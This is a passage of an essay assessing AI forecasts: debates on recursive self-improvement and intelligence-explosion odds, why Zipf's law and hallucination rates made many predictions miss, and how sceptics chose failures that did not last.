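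He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase probably came from its use of AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. His reply is strong for well-defined problems but weaker for expertise "in every field", because a good lawyer or manager often has to work out what the problem is, and may not find out for years whether the answer was right.

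Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models still lack basic learning abilities, that this limits their usefulness, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. His forecast depends on automated researchers making very rapid progress, so it could come true even without a practice environment for every job.

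None of his dates has arrived yet. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives two other forecasts. Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. The outcome won't settle which of them judged the odds better. If the explosion happens, Kokotajlo will have given it at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did, and if it doesn't, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did.

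Erdil's forecast for 2027 is a better test of brittleness. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with a huge variety of games. A single game that it can't beat would prove him wrong, even if the AI's average score were high.

### Why so many forecasts missed

Zipf's law is one possible explanation for estimates like Lenat's. Suppose a team's first million entries halve the share of cases its program has never seen. If the cases follow Zipf's law with s = 1.5, each further halving takes eight times as many entries in total. The share halves again at 8 million entries and again at 64 million, when an eighth of the original share is still missing. A team that expected another million or so entries to finish the job, as would be natural, could therefore have to raise its estimate every few years, even if it was honest and hard-working.

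Forecasts about hallucinations often treated a lower average error rate as the end of the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that larger models stop making spelling mistakes but still make mistakes about arbitrary facts. Someone who had watched spelling improve could easily expect false birthdays to disappear too. Wider use also offsets a lower error rate. A chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day, 10 percent of them false, produces a million false answers a day. If the rate falls to 1 percent while use grows to 100 million answers a day, it still produces a million, and news outlets will still report the worst of them.

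Sceptics typically erred by picking one failure and saying it would last. LeCun's table and Marcus's trophies were poor choices because a clear description of a simple failure gives developers something to test and fix. Predictions that some failures would remain were much more accurate. Bender, a linguist, expected even improved models to fail in more obscure cases, where readers would find the errors harder to notice. Legal tools that cited real cases for things the courts had not held are a good example. But Bender also said that a language model is correct only "by chance", which is hard to reconcile with models that answer more than 90 percent of difficult exam questions correctly.

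Famous forecasts are not a random sample, so we can't tell from them whether optimists or sceptics are right more often. People remember Suleyman's post partly because Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against it. Marcus also chose which of his own predictions to call core. Many of the forecasters had something to gain, such as funding, customers or a reputation as a critic. Sensible forecasts are easy to forget, such as the one Shane Orlick, the president of an AI writing company, gave in the same article that quotes Altman and Bender. He said he didn't know whether the models would ever be perfect, but that they would "probably just continue to get better and better over time".
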